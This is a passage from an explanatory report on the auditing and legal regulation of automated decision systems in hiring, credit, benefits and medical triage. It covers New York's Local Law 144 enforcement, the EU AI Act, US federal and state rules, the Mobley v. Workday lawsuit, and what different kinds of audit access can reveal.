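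The city's enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the responsible city department. The auditors examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). They called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's reviews (summarised in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). According to the Comptroller's own account, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. In such cases, applicants often do not know they have reason to complain. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement,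 NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has agreed to most of the recommendations.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act lists uses it treats as high-risk, including filtering job applications, assessing creditworthiness, deciding who is eligible for public benefits and triaging emergency patients. The list does not include content moderation, and its entry on credit excludes financial fraud detection.

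The duties for these uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products under EU safety laws. The later date could apply to triage software that is part of a medical device. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. A new version of the underlying language model ought to count as such a change if it alters many decisions, but the Act does not settle this.

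The provider, the company that develops the system or puts its name on it, must do most of the testing. An employer that prompts a general-purpose chatbot to shortlist applicants can become the provider, because it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose. The provider must choose measures and thresholds in advance, test the system against them, examine its data for bias and tell buyers how accurate the system is. For recruitment, credit, benefits and triage, the provider normally certifies its own compliance. Regulators can demand the documentation and test data, and in some circumstances the source code.

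The Act requires the organisation that uses the system to monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. Public bodies and lenders must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first use and notify the regulator of the results, but private employers generally do not have to. Providers must design systems so that reviewers are aware of the risk of over-reliance, but the Act does not require anyone to measure how often reviewers accept wrong advice.

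The Omnibus amendments make it easier to test for bias. Such tests often require data on race or health, which EU privacy law restricts. The amendments extend the legal basis for processing this data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### Federal agencies, California and Colorado

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave US federal agencies a year to introduce safeguards for high-impact AI. These include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. The test must reflect expected real-world outcomes. An agency without access to the model or its code must query the system and observe the outputs, or have the vendor run the system on the agency's cases.

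The memorandum does not require an outside audit, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual safeguards. Brookings found that information on risk controls was missing for most high-impact uses. Its figures came from the 2025 inventories, before the April 2026 deadline, so they measure how much work remained rather than how many agencies broke the rules. The ruling against the humanities grant cancellations came from a constitutional lawsuit, so it did not depend on whether anyone had tested ChatGPT.

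The federal government has meanwhile stopped using the legal theory of disparate impact against private employers. Under this theory, a practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended the harm. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department to stop using it, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. The commission's guidance on assessing hiring algorithms has also disappeared, though applicants can still sue.

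California relies on such lawsuits to encourage testing. Under state employment regulations in force since October 2025, a court can consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good and recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. Employers must keep data from their automated decision systems for four years. Separate privacy regulations require many businesses to assess the risks of automated decisions about jobs, credit, housing and health care, but do not require them to measure any particular error rate. From January 2027, these businesses must also notify people and, in many cases, let them opt out. A business can avoid those duties if a person who understands the tool's output reviews each decision and has the authority to change it.

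Colorado replaced its stricter 2024 AI Act weeks before it was due to take effect, when Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026. The new law drops the Act's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It concentrates on notice, record-keeping and human review, as Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* explains. Reviewing cases one at a time is unlikely to reveal a gap in outcomes between groups. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)).

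### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched American case concerns Workday, whose software many large employers use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023 after more than 100 rejections. He and the other plaintiffs allege that Workday's tools disproportionately harm Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, partly because the tools learn from employers' existing workforces. Workday denies this and says that its customers control whom they reject, as Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. The disputed features match applicants to jobs and suggest candidates, and the case does not depend on whether they use language models.

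No court has found that the tools discriminate. The main rulings so far have decided which claims can continue and what evidence the plaintiffs can obtain:

- In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and the argument that Workday is an employment agency, but let the disparate-impact claims proceed. The number of rejections, and one that came within an hour of an application, made automatic rejection plausible, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. At this stage, a judge assumes that the factual allegations are true.
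- In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. More than 15,000 have done so.
- On 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday could withhold its bias tests.
- On 22 June 2026 Lin let claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from California. She also allowed a disability claim alleging that the tools can pick up signs of illness such as medical leave. She dismissed a new claim of discrimination against an Asian American plaintiff and struck out the theory that Workday is liable as an employer for using the tools in its own hiring (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*).
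- In July 2026 Lin refused to allow an immediate appeal on whether federal age law lets applicants bring disparate-impact claims at all (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that it does not, so the age claim could eventually fail whatever the data show.

A long run of rejections is weaker evidence than it looks. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say there were more than 356 million applications and 27 million offers in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance of an offer, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time. But if the chance were 2%, 13% of them would be. People with many rejections are also the most likely to sue.

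Better evidence would compare the selection rates of older and younger applicants for the same jobs, with and without the tool. Suppose employers without the tool advance 10% of younger applicants and 8% of older ones, while employers with it advance 10% and 5%. The gap is 2 points without the tool and 5 points with it. Comparing the same employers before and after they started using the tool would be more convincing, because employers that buy it may differ from those that do not.

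The plaintiffs have struggled to get such data. Beeler found that the applicant records belong to Workday's customers and that Workday has no right to demand them. The bias tests were privileged because Workday's lawyers had curated the data to give legal advice, and Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator. Beeler did order Workday to produce some records about its own workforce and hiring practices, since it uses the same tools (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Those records cover only one employer, but the plaintiffs can subpoena the others. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) advises employers to negotiate access to their own scoring data and bias-test results before they sign a contract.

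In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November, saying that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on causation. It also says that applicants reported the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not (Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026)). If so, the rejections alone are poor evidence against the tool. But people who joined the case because of repeated rejections would probably report them from both groups of employers, so the comparison does not show that the tool had no effect. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

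The plaintiffs argue that Morehouse College, a historically Black college on Mobley's résumé, could have signalled his race. An expert with access to the tools could change the college, or remove a period of medical leave, and see whether the scores change. The scores could move either way, since Karvonen and Marks found that some language models favoured Morehouse alumni. If the plaintiffs establish a disparity, Workday could still defend the scores as a measure of job-related qualifications. The court would then need evidence on whether high-scoring applicants do the job better, and whether another method would work as well with a smaller disparity.

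### What different kinds of access can reveal

An auditor's conclusions depend on what access the organisation or the court gives them. An outside auditor can send the model queries. With the logs and prompts, an auditor can see what the model received and returned, and with records of decisions and outcomes, they can see who got a place and what happened afterwards.

| Question | Queries from outside | Logs and prompts | Decisions and outcomes |
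|---|---|---|---|
| Does changing a name change the answer? | Yes, for the prompt tested | Yes, if the auditor can rerun the live prompt | No |
| Does the model receive the whole document? | Rarely | Yes | No |
| Did an update change the answers? | Only if someone ran the same queries before | Yes, if the logs record versions and the auditor can rerun old cases | They may show a shift, but not its cause |
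| What share of each group gets a place? | No | Only if the logs include groups and final decisions | Yes |
| Do reviewers correct the model's errors? | No | They show overrides, not whether these were right | Only with the model's original outputs and reference answers |
| How many true cases does the system miss? | No | No, without new reference answers | Yes, if someone also checks unselected cases |

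The discrimination audits of language models described earlier used queries, so they could not show how a model would respond to a particular employer's live prompt. ProPublica needed the code to find that the contract tool cut documents short, and Bommasani and colleagues needed the algorithms' recommendations to calculate selection rates for each job.

A serious audit needs more than one kind of access. A hospital tool's decisions may show that it misses many older patients, but the auditor needs the prompts to find out that the software cuts off their longer medical histories. A New York audit requires scores or selections by group, so it can find a gap between groups without explaining it. Under the EU Act, regulators will be able to ask for much more, but they will see how a system affects people only if its users keep records of their decisions.

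### Should the law require outside audits?

People whom a system ranks low seldom know enough to challenge it, and the organisation that chose the system has little reason to publish its faults. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes Local Law 144 as meant to make employers account for how their systems treat the actual population of job seekers. The Workday case adds another reason for legal requirements, because a company can test for bias and keep the results privileged. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct their testing so that the results are privileged. Results that the law requires a company to submit to a regulator would be harder to withhold.

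Cost is a weak objection to requiring some tests but a strong one to requiring others. Running the 4,000 matched pairs in the earlier calculation, enough to detect a gap of about one percentage point, would cost $160 at two cents a call. Finding missed cases takes far more human work. A doctor who spent five minutes on each of the 3,000 unflagged patients in the earlier audit example would need 250 hours. A law could require the cheap tests everywhere and the expensive ones only for systems that can cause serious harm. A vendor's customers could also share test cases, though each would have to run them with its own settings.

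An auditor cannot compare groups without knowing who belongs to them, but collecting that information conflicts with applicants' privacy. The information is often missing, as it was for most applicants in the pymetrics data. Tests with matched applications avoid the problem because the applicants are invented. To measure real selection rates, an employer can ask applicants to volunteer the information, store it apart from their applications and give it only to the auditor. Some applicants will decline, and the auditor should report how many.

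Trade secrets justify limiting what is published more than limiting what auditors can see. An auditor can measure selection and miss rates without seeing how the model works, and can inspect prompts under a confidentiality agreement. The case for secrecy is stronger in fraud detection, where publishing the test cases or thresholds would help criminals. A bank could still publish its estimated miss rate and give the details to a regulator.

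The best-supported objection to mandatory tests is that they become formalities. In New York, the employer decides whether the law applies and hires the auditor, the auditor calculates a ratio that may have little to do with the real cut-off, and the city department overlooked most of the apparent violations. More audits of this kind would achieve little. An audit is more likely to find a fault if the employer cannot choose the auditor, the measure uses the real threshold or number of places, and a regulator repeats a sample of the tests. These changes would cost more and would need a regulator with technical staff. New York's experience suggests that a legislature should fund that regulator before it passes the law.
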